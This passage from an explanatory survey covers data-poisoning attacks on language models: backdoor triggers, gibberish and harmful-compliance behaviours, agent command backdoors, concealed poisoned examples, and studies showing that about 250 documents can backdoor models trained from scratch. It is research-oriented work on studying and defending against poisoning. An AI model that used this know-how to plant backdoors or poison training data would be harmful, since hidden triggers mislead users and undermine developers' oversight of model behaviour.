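# How many poisoned training examples it takes to change a language model: training from scratch and continued training compared

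## Poisoned examples, stages of training and how success is measured

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's behaviour by inserting or changing examples in its training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are an obvious target because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text written by strangers. Someone who gets text into that data can try to plant a behaviour that the developer neither wants nor notices. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been measuring how much text this takes for models trained from scratch, models whose training is resumed part-way, and finished models adapted to a new task. Some papers report the amount as a number of documents and others as a percentage of the corpus, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their results.

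### What happens in a training run

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and out comes a probability for every token that might follow. Training nudges the weights so that the tokens which really do come next in the training text get higher probability. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

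$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own right answers. That is convenient for developers and also for attackers: whatever stands in the corpus counts as a right answer, gibberish included.

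Training adjusts the weights in rounds. In each round, the computer takes a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the model's error on that batch (the gradient), and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Each such update is a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and publish their data, code and intermediate states. The smaller model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 1.5 million gradient steps. Its input window was 8,192 tokens, so each batch held about 500 sequences of text. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then fell to a tenth of that, so, other things equal, a document seen late in the run changes the weights less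 than one seen near the peak. If someone scattered 300 poisoned documents at random through a run of this length, one would appear about every 5,000 steps.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model part-way through training. Resuming a run faithfully requires both the weights and the training algorithm's running record of recent gradients. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) could restart the training of an open model half-way only because its makers had published both the weights and the gradient record.

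### The stages of training, and who supplies the text

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing. It starts from random weights and trains the model on large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages, is a standard source. Developers clean the text beforehand by removing menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages, and by filtering out low-quality or toxic content. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

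Everything after that, up to the finished assistant, is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of the desired behaviour, mostly requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then steers it towards responses that people, or another model, rated higher. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics or code. The Olmo 3 run followed this sequence but added two short stages before post-training, first on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

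The important difference between the stages for an attacker is who writes the text. Like most of the literature, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats pre-training data as coming from the open web, where anyone can post, and post-training data as usually privately curated and safe. But Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they add that researchers know less about how practical that would be. The fine-tuning datasets that van Duijn and colleagues list also include WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations between the public and ChatGPT, so a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset like this is again training on strangers' text. The boundary between the stages is also less clear than their names suggest, since Ettinger and colleagues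 deliberately put instruction examples into the 100-billion-token stage, well before post-training began.

Poisoning experiments introduce poisoned examples at different points in this sequence. Training from scratch means pre-training that starts from randomly initialised weights. Continued pre-training means further next-word training on general text, starting from a checkpoint. Researchers often use it as an affordable substitute for part of a full run. Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model and trains it on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Pre-training a large commercial model can take months, according to van Duijn and colleagues, while fine-tuning one typically takes minutes to hours. This difference largely explains why there are so many more fine-tuning experiments.

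### Backdoors and the behaviours that researchers plant

Most work on poison counts concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, string or other feature. The attacker wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time so that ordinary testing misses the backdoor, since testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to type it by accident.

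The trigger is often a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker must also get it to the model later, for instance by placing it on a page that the model will process. Hu and colleagues also tested triggers that would occur naturally in the target's own files, so the attacker would not have to do anything more once the model is in use.

Four kinds of backdoor behaviour recur. The simplest is gibberish, where the model produces random text after the trigger. The literature calls this denial of service because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears. In language switching, the trigger makes a model that has been writing in English continue in German. A harmful-compliance backdoor makes a model comply with dangerous requests it would normally refuse. In an agent, a model whose output another program carries out as actions, the trigger can make the model issue a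 command that the attacker chose, which then runs on the user's machine.

We have no reason to assume that producing gibberish and switching to German are equally hard to learn. A model that produces gibberish has stopped doing what it learned to do, whereas one that switches to German must stay fluent and on topic while changing only the language. Souly and colleagues tested both partly for this reason. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for gibberish may therefore be a poor guide to how many are needed for a behaviour that involves judgement.

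### Scoring a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests with the trigger in which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. A high ASR alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. If the attack is meant to make the model switch to German, for example, a model that answers everything in German has an ASR of 100% without having a backdoor. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of tests without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. A model that reacts to any odd-looking phrase could still score well on both measures. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of tests with a similar but wrong trigger in which the model behaves normally, detects this problem. An attacker wants all three to be high.

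Measuring success requires deciding whether each response counts as a successful attack. This is trivial for language switching, which is one advantage of using it as a test. For harmful compliance, Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify each response as compliance or refusal.

The number of responses drawn per prompt can also change the ASR greatly. Hu and colleagues draw 32 responses to each triggered prompt and, in their headline figures, count a success if at least one contains the command. If a model misbehaves in 7% of its responses to every triggered prompt, and the responses are independent, the ASR is 7% with one response per prompt and about 90% with 32. Counting this way is reasonable because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Hu and colleagues also publish the single-response figures, but their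 32-response percentages aren't comparable with an ASR from a study that drew one response per prompt.

Gibberish needs a different yardstick, because there is no specific output to look for. The usual choice is perplexity. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text, in view of the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens is then one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

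$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave each token a probability of one in ten, and 500 if it gave each token a probability of one in five hundred. Tokens drawn more or less at random have very high perplexity, whereas fluent text has low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable from the ones before them.

Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity per token of the continuations. They count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text has noticeably degraded. The threshold is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how the output reads, and the average does not show what share of the 300 continuations degraded. The measure would also miss some failures, such as a model that repeats a single word,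 because that output is useless but has very low perplexity. A rise in perplexity is therefore good evidence that the backdoor the experimenters planted works, but it cannot be converted into an attack success rate (ASR).

### Why some backdoors can only be tested after post-training

Souly and colleagues explain that researchers cannot watch a harmful-compliance backdoor develop during pre-training, though doing so would be more informative. A base model has had no safety training, so it will continue the opening of a harmful text with more harmful text, with or without the trigger. Because there is no normal refusal for the backdoor to override, the test cannot distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one until post-training has taught the model to refuse.

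This means finishing every pre-training run and then putting each model through instruction and safety fine-tuning before measuring anything. That takes a lot of compute, and researchers lose the curve showing how many poisoned examples the model had seen when the behaviour first appeared. If a model refuses despite the trigger after post-training, they also can't tell whether it never learned the backdoor or later training removed it. Gibberish and language switching avoid these problems because they are abnormal at every stage, so researchers can test for them at any checkpoint. In its plain-language account of the study, Anthropic gives this as one of two reasons for choosing gibberish, and notes that backdoors that produce vulnerable code can also be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

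In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the counts for pre-training come from gibberish and language switching, while the counts for harmful compliance all come from fine-tuning. Comparing these counts therefore means comparing different behaviours as well as different stages of training.

Backdoors that make an agent issue an attacker's command can also be hard to detect early. Issuing that command is never normal, so in principle one can test for it early, and Hu and colleagues measured it after every stage. They found little after pre-training because the base model had not yet learned the conversational format used in the test. The backdoor emerged after supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format. A low score at a pre-training checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the poison failed.

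### Count against rate

There are two natural ways to say how much poison a dataset contains. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in training. The poison rate is the poisoned share of all the training data. (Poison density is narrower: the share of poisoned examples within a single batch. A batch of 500 with 50 poisoned examples has a density of 10%, whatever the rest of the corpus looks like.)

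Take a dataset of one million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and let it grow tenfold.

| | 1 million documents | 10 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate held at 0.1% | 1,000 poisoned | 10,000 poisoned |
| Count held at 1,000 | 0.1% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned |

If a backdoor's success depends on the poisoning rate, adding clean text weakens the attack, and 1,000 poisoned documents should be too few for the larger dataset. If it depends on the count, 1,000 are enough for both datasets and the extra 9,000 in the top row are unnecessary.

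Both rates and counts can be ambiguous. A rate can refer to documents or to tokens, and the two percentages differ when poisoned documents are unusually long or short. In the smaller dataset above, if a poisoned document has 2,000 tokens and a clean one has 1,000, then 0.1% of documents is about 0.2% of tokens. A count depends on what one calls an example. The 250 poisoned documents in the best-known result, from October 2025, averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. That is ten times as many documents with nearly the same number of tokens. Repetition also makes counts ambiguous, since developers sometimes include good documents more than once, and each repeat of a poisoned document exposes the model to it again.

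The choice between count and rate matters partly because models train on different amounts of text. The usual reference for how much text a model needs is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that doubling the number of parameters should go with doubling the number of tokens. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and used the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks. "Chinchilla-optimal" has come to mean trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

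The constant ratio follows from a short piece of algebra. Write the model's prediction error as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens, and the other letters constants that one fits to experiments. Computing cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. Hold that product fixed, minimise $L$, and the best split satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) stresses the empirical finding that does the work here: $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come out nearly equal. Then $D/N = (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, and the budget has dropped out. With $\alpha$ at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires $B$ to be about 2.85 times $A$.

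A Chinchilla-optimal model with one billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, that means 20 million poisoned tokens for the small model and 2 billion for the large one. At 1,000 tokens per document, the attacker needs 20,000 documents for the small model and 2 million for the large one, so large models are harder to poison because they train on more text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models lose this protection, and the same 20,000 documents work on both, even though they make up only 0.001% of the larger corpus.

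Real training runs often widen the difference, because going above the optimum of 20 tokens per parameter raises the error only slightly. On a curve that *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fits to the Chinchilla results, doubling the ratio raises the error by only about 0.3%, and increasing it tenfold raises the error by about 3%. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run may accept that increase or a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 850 tokens per parameter, so a fixed poison rate would require about forty times as much poisoned text as in a Chinchilla-optimal run of the same model.

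An experiment meant to decide between count and rate must therefore vary the amount of clean text. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so count and rate rise and fall together, and no comparison among their runs can show which one the attacker needs.

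## 2021 to early 2025: counts for fine-tuning, percentages for pre-training

Before October 2025, researchers usually reported poisoned fine-tuning data as a number of examples and poisoned pre-training data as a percentage. An attacker who targets a fine-tuning dataset has to get individual examples into a collection of perhaps a few thousand, so it is natural to count them. A pre-training corpus has billions or trillions of tokens, so it is easier to think of the attacker as controlling a share of the web. The choice of unit affected how vulnerable large models appeared. The fine-tuning studies suggested that they were, if anything, easier to poison, whereas the percentages made them seem harder to poison.

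### Fine-tuning with a hundred poisoned examples or fewer

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence positive if it contained a trigger phrase they had chosen. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that users would type on their own, such as a film title. With 50 poisoned examples that contained the phrase, the attack succeeded on all 100 negative test sentences for each of three phrases. Accuracy on normal sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

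A developer who noticed the problem could find those 50 examples by searching for the phrase. Wallace and colleagues therefore also made concealed examples, which shared no words with the trigger but moved the model's weights in a similar direction. Fifty of these gave an ASR of 49% for the film title, about half the ASR from the same number of unconcealed examples.

The training set had 67,439 examples, so 50 poisoned examples give a poison rate of 0.07%. But most of the examples in the set are fragments of longer sentences. Without the fragments, the set has 6,970 examples and the rate is 0.7%. The rate depends on whether fragments count as clean examples, even though the attacker has done the same thing in both cases.

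The same paper includes two harder tasks. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively about a brand of phone. The model began to do so only after at least 50 poisoned examples that named the phone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its texts about the phone were negative. In the other task, they trained a translation model from scratch on 160,239 pairs of German and English sentences and tried to make it mistranslate the name of a drink. With more than 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded consistently on all 36 test sentences. This early count for training from scratch is about as low as the counts for fine-tuning. However, it is weak evidence about large language models, because a translation model learns from pairs that give the right output for each input, and pre-training on running text is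 less direct.

Some fine-tuning studies reported percentages instead of counts. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) showed that poisoning 1% of the data could make a fine-tuned classifier output their chosen label for over 80% of test inputs containing the trigger.

The figure people came to associate with fine-tuning, about 100 examples, comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). By then developers were fine-tuning models on hundreds of tasks at once, each with written instructions, and some developers took examples from their own users. Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few of these tasks would affect tasks the attacker had never touched. They used Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models with 770 million, 3 billion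 and 11 billion parameters.

Their first attack resembled the one on film reviews. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, and put poisoned examples into five of them. They then tested the models on thirteen other classification tasks, using negative or toxic texts with the trigger phrase inserted. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive or harmless, without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

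Those 100 examples carried false labels, which a careful human checker might notice. Wan and colleagues also tried correctly labelled poison, so the attack relied only on the choice of texts. One hundred such examples, about the minimum for a useful effect, gave 55.6%, while 200 gave 71.6% and 400 gave 77.6%. An attacker who has to get past human reviewers therefore needs several times as many examples and still does worse.

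Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or passes through the whole dataset, so the model saw each of the 100 poisoned examples ten times, for 1,000 exposures in total. When they stopped after two epochs, or 200 exposures, the success rate was only 21.4%. A pre-training run usually passes over most of its text once, so an attacker might need many more distinct documents to produce the same number of exposures. Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples also made up about 2% of their small dataset, a far higher share than anyone could expect to reach on the web.

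In a second experiment Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whatever when the trigger phrase appeared. They trained on 756 tasks, tested on 119 others, and measured how far the score fell, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they inserted the phrase. For a clean model the drop was 8.1 points. They then kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied only how many tasks these were spread across:

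- With two poisoned tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, which is barely more than for the clean model.
- With 18 tasks, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs.
- With 36 tasks, it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

The same number of examples could therefore have almost no effect or wreck the model's output, depending on where they were. Even in the study that did most to make counts familiar, the count alone did not fully describe the dose.

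### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another. In the classification attack, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of the 770-million-parameter model, and larger models reached a given error rate in fewer epochs. In the attack meant to make the model fail at everything, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0.

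In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered the earlier evidence inconclusive because it came from two experiments on three sizes of one model family, with no statistical tests. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%) were poisoned. Training ran for five epochs, so each example was used five times. To save computing, they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of adjusting all of the model's own.

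They tested three behaviours. In the first, the poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into harmless passages from books. In the second, they were answers hostile to one politician, as if a developer had collected unbalanced news. Neither has a trigger, so the change shows up whenever the subject comes up. Only the third was a backdoor. The model was meant to write safe code if the prompt mentioned one year and code with a security flaw if it mentioned the next.

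For each behaviour, another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues took the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. They then fitted

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model family and $\gamma_p$ a constant for each poison rate. The constants remove differences between families and between doses, so $\beta$ captures what goes with size alone. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more from the same poison.

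After five epochs, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022). If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.15 more on the harmful-answer score and 0.09 more on the political-bias score, which is noticeable but not enormous. The trend for the code backdoor was also positive ($\beta$ = 0.024, p = 0.129), but it could have been chance.

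Google's Gemma 2 was the one family that went against the trend, with its larger versions learning less from the poison than its smaller ones. With Gemma 2 excluded, the effect of size was statistically significant for nearly every behaviour and epoch, including the later epochs of the code backdoor. Excluding the only exception is a doubtful way to strengthen a result, but Bowen and colleagues report the figures both with and without it. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

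So the evidence that larger models are easier to poison was fairly good for behaviours without a trigger, but weaker for backdoors. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT models through the company's public service, and most of them did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 2% of the data poisoned. One hundred examples were therefore often too few to teach a behaviour more complicated than a wrong label.

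Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of model size. Larger models generally learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Only the first explanation should apply to pre-training, because there is no safety training yet to remove. They also warn that the share of poisoned data on the web might be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest rate they tested. They found no sign that the size trend depended on the poisoning rate, but they did not test whether this holds at lower rates.

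### Pre-training with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned

Fine-tuning experiments do not show whether poison from the web would still affect a model after post-training. Pre-training a model from scratch is expensive, and before late 2024 researchers had mostly approximated it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* as the first study to test whether an attacker can compromise a language model during pre-training.

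Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the code and data of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo run. They say this roughly follows the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but because the token budget was fixed, this holds only for the larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model had about 14 tokens per parameter and the smallest had about 166.

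The standard dose was 0.1% of tokens, or 100 million, scattered at random through the corpus. The researchers wrote the poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant to affect the later chatbot. These conversations used different formats from the one the chatbots would later use, since a real attacker would not know which format the developer would choose. After pre-training, the researchers put each model through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Both stages used clean data and included safety training.

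They planted one behaviour in each model, with four different aims:

The researchers counted a response as gibberish if a separate model, Llama 3, gave it a perplexity above 100. They reported the share of such responses, whereas Souly and colleagues later used the average rise in perplexity. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models.

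In the prompt-stealing attack, the trigger should make the model repeat everything in its input, which might include a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any one response revealed. They compared the backdoor with a known attack that uses a cleverly worded request on a clean model. The backdoor did slightly worse than that attack on the 604-million-parameter model and better on models with more than a billion parameters.

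**Harmful compliance.** After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by any consistent measure.

**Changed beliefs.** This attack had no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and tried to make the model favour one product in each pair and the false answer in each comparison. They held back ten questions on each for testing. After post-training, poisoned models gave more probability to the attacker's preferred answers for both products and facts.

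Three of the four therefore survived. The failure of the fourth, harmful compliance, is hard to interpret because the models did not refuse normally when the trigger was present. They often lapsed into incoherent text, so something of the backdoor had remained. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to produce a coherent answer to a dangerous request. This is plausible, since their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained original. The result also differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them. These runs do not show that safety training protects a fully trained model. Tests like these are also limited because they cover only what a chatbot writes and not what an agent does, as Hu and colleagues point out.

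A budget of 100 million tokens is also a lot of poison. The belief attack had 40 training questions for each of 100 pairs, or 4,000 distinct conversations. At about 50 tokens per conversation, each would have to appear about 500 times to fill the budget. Success under those conditions shows that pre-training poison can last, but it is little evidence of how much an attacker needs.

Zhang and colleagues used gibberish, their most effective attack, to look for a lower limit on the share of poisoned tokens. They trained all five model sizes again with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens poisoned (10 million, 1 million and 100,000 tokens). The 0.01% models behaved much like the 0.1% ones. A clear effect still survived post-training at 0.001%, but they claim none for 0.0001%. The minimum for this backdoor was therefore between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

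The paper gives no document counts, but the gibberish replies were at most 256 tokens long, so a million tokens would have meant at least about three thousand documents. A million tokens is only about two and a half times the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the October 2025 result, though the two tests differ because Zhang and colleagues measured their models after post-training. A reader in 2024 could still have worked out that about a million tokens were enough, but the paper reported 0.001%, and nearly everyone who cited it repeated a percentage.

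### Medical misinformation without a trigger

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes an attack that changes a model's answers for all users. The researchers generated false medical articles with a language model, added them to The Pile, a widely used training corpus, and trained models on it from scratch. According to *Poison the AI Well*, Futurism's news report on the study, they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In the vaccine experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles of about 500 tokens each, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

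TechSpot adds that at a rate of 0.001%, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. Clean models also make medical errors and this figure gives no baseline, so the rise of 4.8%, which is small, is the better guide. Zhang and colleagues used the same dose, 1 million tokens in 100 billion, and produced a backdoor that clearly worked. One likely reason for the difference is that the corpus already contained many accurate texts about vaccines, which counteract the poisoned ones, while a normal corpus contains nothing to counteract a trigger that appears only in the poisoned documents.

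TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Alber and colleagues held the percentage of poisoned data fixed, so 20 times as many tokens (2 trillion instead of 100 billion) meant 20 times as many articles (40,000 instead of 2,000). This scaling may be roughly right for misinformation that competes with accurate text on the same subject, but there was no particular reason to believe it for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

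### Why percentages made large models look safer

Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker's share stays constant as the corpus grows, at a billion tokens for every trillion, or 0.1%. They defended this figure as realistic by citing an estimate from Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo data, so tampering with it alone could poison about 0.27% of the corpus. This is a reasonable argument for one corpus, but it doesn't support a constant percentage, because Wikipedia doesn't grow when a developer scrapes more of the web. In a corpus ten times as large, the same edits would make up only about 0.027%.

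The idea that an attack requires a fixed share of the corpus also has some intuitive appeal. Suppose one developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens that include 2,000 poisoned articles, and another trains one on 2 trillion tokens that include the same 2,000. The second model makes many more updates on clean text between one poisoned article and the next, and each of them could undo some of what it has learned from the poison. If so, the attacker must add poison in proportion to the clean text to have the same effect.

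For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take 5.9 billion tokens, or about 12 million articles of the length used in the vaccine experiment. Even 0.001% would take about 119,000 articles. Souly and colleagues describe such volumes as unrealistic and say that assuming a fixed percentage therefore implied that the practical risk shrinks as models grow.

The fine-tuning results suggested the opposite, because a larger model seemed to learn more from the same examples. In pre-training, a larger model is trained on more clean text, which may dilute the poison, but it should also learn more from each poisoned document. None of these experiments varied the amount of clean data separately, so none could show which effect is larger.

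| Experiment | Training data | Poison tried | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, film reviews | 67,439 examples | 1 to 50 examples | up to 0.07% of examples |
| Wan and colleagues, classification | about 5,000 examples | 20 to 400 examples | about 0.4% to 8% of examples |
| Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 examples | 25 to 100 examples | 0.5% to 2% of examples |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 100 billion tokens | 100,000 to 100 million tokens | 0.0001% to 0.1% of tokens |
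| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 0.001% of tokens |

Within each row, the training data stay the same size, so the count and rate of poisoned examples rise together. Across rows, Wan and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000, while Wallace and colleagues needed 50 or fewer in a dataset more than ten times as large. This is weak evidence that the rate is not decisive, because the models, tasks and number of epochs also differed.

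The computation required for pre-training explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested seven poisoned settings at five model sizes, which took 35 pre-training runs, and testing several corpus sizes would have multiplied that number. Computation cannot explain the gap in fine-tuning, where Bowen and colleagues' runs took three to nine hours each. Fine-tuning researchers were mostly asking whether an attack was possible and whether larger models were more vulnerable, and a fixed dataset is a sensible way to answer both questions.

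Souly and colleagues say they were the first to show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the 2024 study that gave its doses as percentages.

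## October 2025: 250 documents in models trained from scratch

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published an experiment that could help show whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor both in models with 600 million parameters and in models with 13 billion parameters, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In a short announcement of the result, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, UK AISI concluded that poisoning attacks could be more feasible than people had believed.

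### The 72 training runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each trained on a Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers trained models of each size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

In the first twelve combinations, the dataset grew with the model. To vary the amount of text separately, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the optimal amount, again with all three counts of poisoned documents. This added twelve more combinations. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently by chance.

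Only the two smaller sizes got the extra runs, probably because larger models take much more compute to train. The 13-billion-parameter model has more parameters and trains on more tokens, so one run takes about as much compute as 470 runs of the 600-million-parameter model. Doubling the largest model's data would have doubled that compute.

The backdoor was the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had found to be their most effective. In each poisoned document, nonsense followed the trigger, so ordinary next-word training taught the model to predict nonsense after it. The researchers scattered the documents at random through the corpus. They ran the perplexity test at regular intervals during training, with a rise of more than 50 counting as a success.

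### 420,000 tokens

Anthropic estimates that the 250 documents contain roughly 420,000 tokens, or about 1,680 each. The poison rate is this total divided by the size of each corpus, and the average distance between poisoned documents is the size of the corpus divided by 250.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
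| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The token total is less certain than the document count. The average poisoned document would be 1,680 tokens long, but the maximum lengths Anthropic gives for its parts add up to only about 1,200. The difference may come from how the researchers counted tokens in random text. It could change the percentages in the table by a factor of about two, but all by the same factor, so the comparison between model sizes is unaffected.

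By Anthropic's figures, 100 documents contain 168,000 tokens and 250 contain 420,000. Both amounts fall between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, the range that contained the minimum dose in Zhang and colleagues' runs, so the October 2025 result doesn't contradict the older one.

### Results with 100, 250 and 500 documents

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at all four sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in each case, over four times the threshold.

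The runs with 500 documents were the most alike. In all four sizes, the trigger had almost no effect for the first 20 to 25% of training. Its effect then grew steeply until about 55% and fluctuated after that, and the final increases were between about 355 and 460. The runs with 250 documents were less uniform:

| Model, with 250 documents | Point in training where the rise begins | Poisoned documents seen by then | Increase in perplexity late in training |
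|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | about 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | about 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and least thoroughly, although its poison rate was 22 times that of the largest. If the rate mattered most, one would expect the opposite. The result also makes Anthropic's summary of the finding, "Model size does not matter for poisoning success", a little too strong for the 250-document runs. An increase of 240 still means useless text, so the attack worked by the researchers' own standard, but it succeeded by a fairly narrow margin in the smallest model and a comfortable one in the three larger models.

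Text without the trigger stayed normal throughout, with a low and steady perplexity in every run. This is unsurprising at such low doses. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the damage that poison does to a model's general quality, with no backdoor involved, and had to use much larger shares of poison to measure it. They compared poisoned and clean models trained from scratch under otherwise identical conditions and defined

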